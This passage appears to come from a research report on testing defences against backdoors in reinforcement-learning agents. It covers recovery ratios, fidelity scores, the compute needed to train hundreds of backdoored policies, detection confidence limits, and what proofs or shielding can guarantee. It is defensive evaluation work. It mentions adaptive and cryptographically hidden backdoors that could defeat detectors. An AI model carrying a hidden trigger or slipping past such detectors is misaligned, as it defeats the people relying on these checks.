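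The attack with the lowest recovery ratio isn't always the most harmful, though. Suppose an agent normally scores 100. If a strong attack lowers its score to 0 and the defence recovers 80% of the loss, the agent scores 80. If a weak attack lowers its score to 80 and the defence recovers half the loss, the agent scores 90. The strong attack leaves the agent with a lower score despite its higher recovery ratio, so the team should also report the lowest defended score in each game.

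The test should report clean scores alongside recovery ratios. In its backdoor-removal rounds, TrojAI used a "fidelity" score that multiplies the share of the attack's success that the defence removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that it kept. A similar product would lower a recovery ratio of 0.8 to 0.67 if the treatment also cut the agent's clean score from 400 to 335. This would show harm that the recovery ratio alone misses, but the test should still report the two parts separately, since users may weigh them differently.

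The lowest of several noisy results also tends to fall below its true value. If the true ratio were 0.90 in all twelve combinations and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measurement would average about 0.82. The team can correct for this by training new policies for the worst combination and measuring it again.

### Policies and computing time

The table below estimates what it would take to test four defences (SHINE, BIRD, BehaviorGuard and the subspace filter) on four attack families and three training algorithms. All four attacks can share the same clean policies, so each algorithm needs only one set of 20 or 59.

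| | 20 per combination | 59 per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored policies | 240 | 708 |
| Clean policies | 60 | 177 |
| Training | 1,200 hours | 3,540 hours |
| Running the four defences | 3,260 hours | 9,620 hours |
| Direct retraining | 585 hours | 1,730 hours |
| Total on one graphics card | about 5,000 hours | about 14,900 hours |

The times for the defences come from Yu and colleagues' Atari measurements, which add up to 10.9 hours per policy. For direct retraining, the estimate uses the 1.95 hours that SHINE's own retraining took. The training estimate assumes that each attempt takes two hours and that half of attempts produce a usable policy. That success rate is plausible because NIST released 240 Safety Gymnasium agents and had another 240 left over, some surplus and others not good enough.

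The smaller version would take about four weeks on eight graphics cards, and the larger one about eleven. Training time is the most uncertain part of this estimate. Ashcraft and colleagues needed at most 5 million observations to train a LavaWorld agent but hundreds of millions for Colorful Memory, so a harder task could multiply the training time.

Testing an adaptive attack on each defence under each algorithm, again with 20 policies for each combination, would add 240 backdoored policies and about 1,600 hours. Designing those attacks would take more time. The project would be substantial for a university group but much smaller than TrojAI, which produced more than 19,000 models.

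If a detector caught all 59 backdoored policies in every combination in the larger version, the team could say with 95% confidence that its detection rate exceeds 95% even in the worst combination. Testing twelve combinations doesn't weaken this conclusion, because a combination with a lower true rate would have less than a 5% chance of having all 59 caught. The team could use fewer policies by starting with 20 in each combination and adding more only where the defence does well enough to make a 95% rate plausible.

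### What a proof could add

One can object that no finite set of attacks proves generality. The confidence limits cover only new policies made in the same way as those in the test, and can't be extended to attacks invented later, because attackers don't pick their methods at random from the test's list.

This objection is correct, but the test is still useful. One clear failure on a held-out attack would disprove the claim that a defence works against every attack. A series of successes would make a narrower claim more credible, especially if the attacks break different assumptions and a capable team has tried to find another attack that defeats the defence.

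A proof can cover infinitely many attacks at once, provided they meet its assumptions. The theorem behind the subspace filter, for example, removes the need to test each trigger it covers. But experiments are still necessary to find out how often real attacks meet the assumptions, as the missing tile in Breakout showed.

There may also be limits to what any detector can achieve. Reese and colleagues say backdoors hidden with cryptography are especially challenging in theory. They also conclude that current methods can't guarantee complete removal, and that provable guarantees would be a major advance.

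A proof that a defence prevents a specific harm might be more attainable than a proof about the backdoor itself. In LavaWorld, a shield could block every forward move into a lava square. If the shield knows the true map and controls the final action, the agent can never enter the lava, whatever the trigger and however the attacker trained the agent. This is the older kind of shielding from safe reinforcement learning. Its guarantee depends on a map that the attacker can't alter, and it covers only the harm its designer specified, so a backdoored agent could still wander until time ran out.
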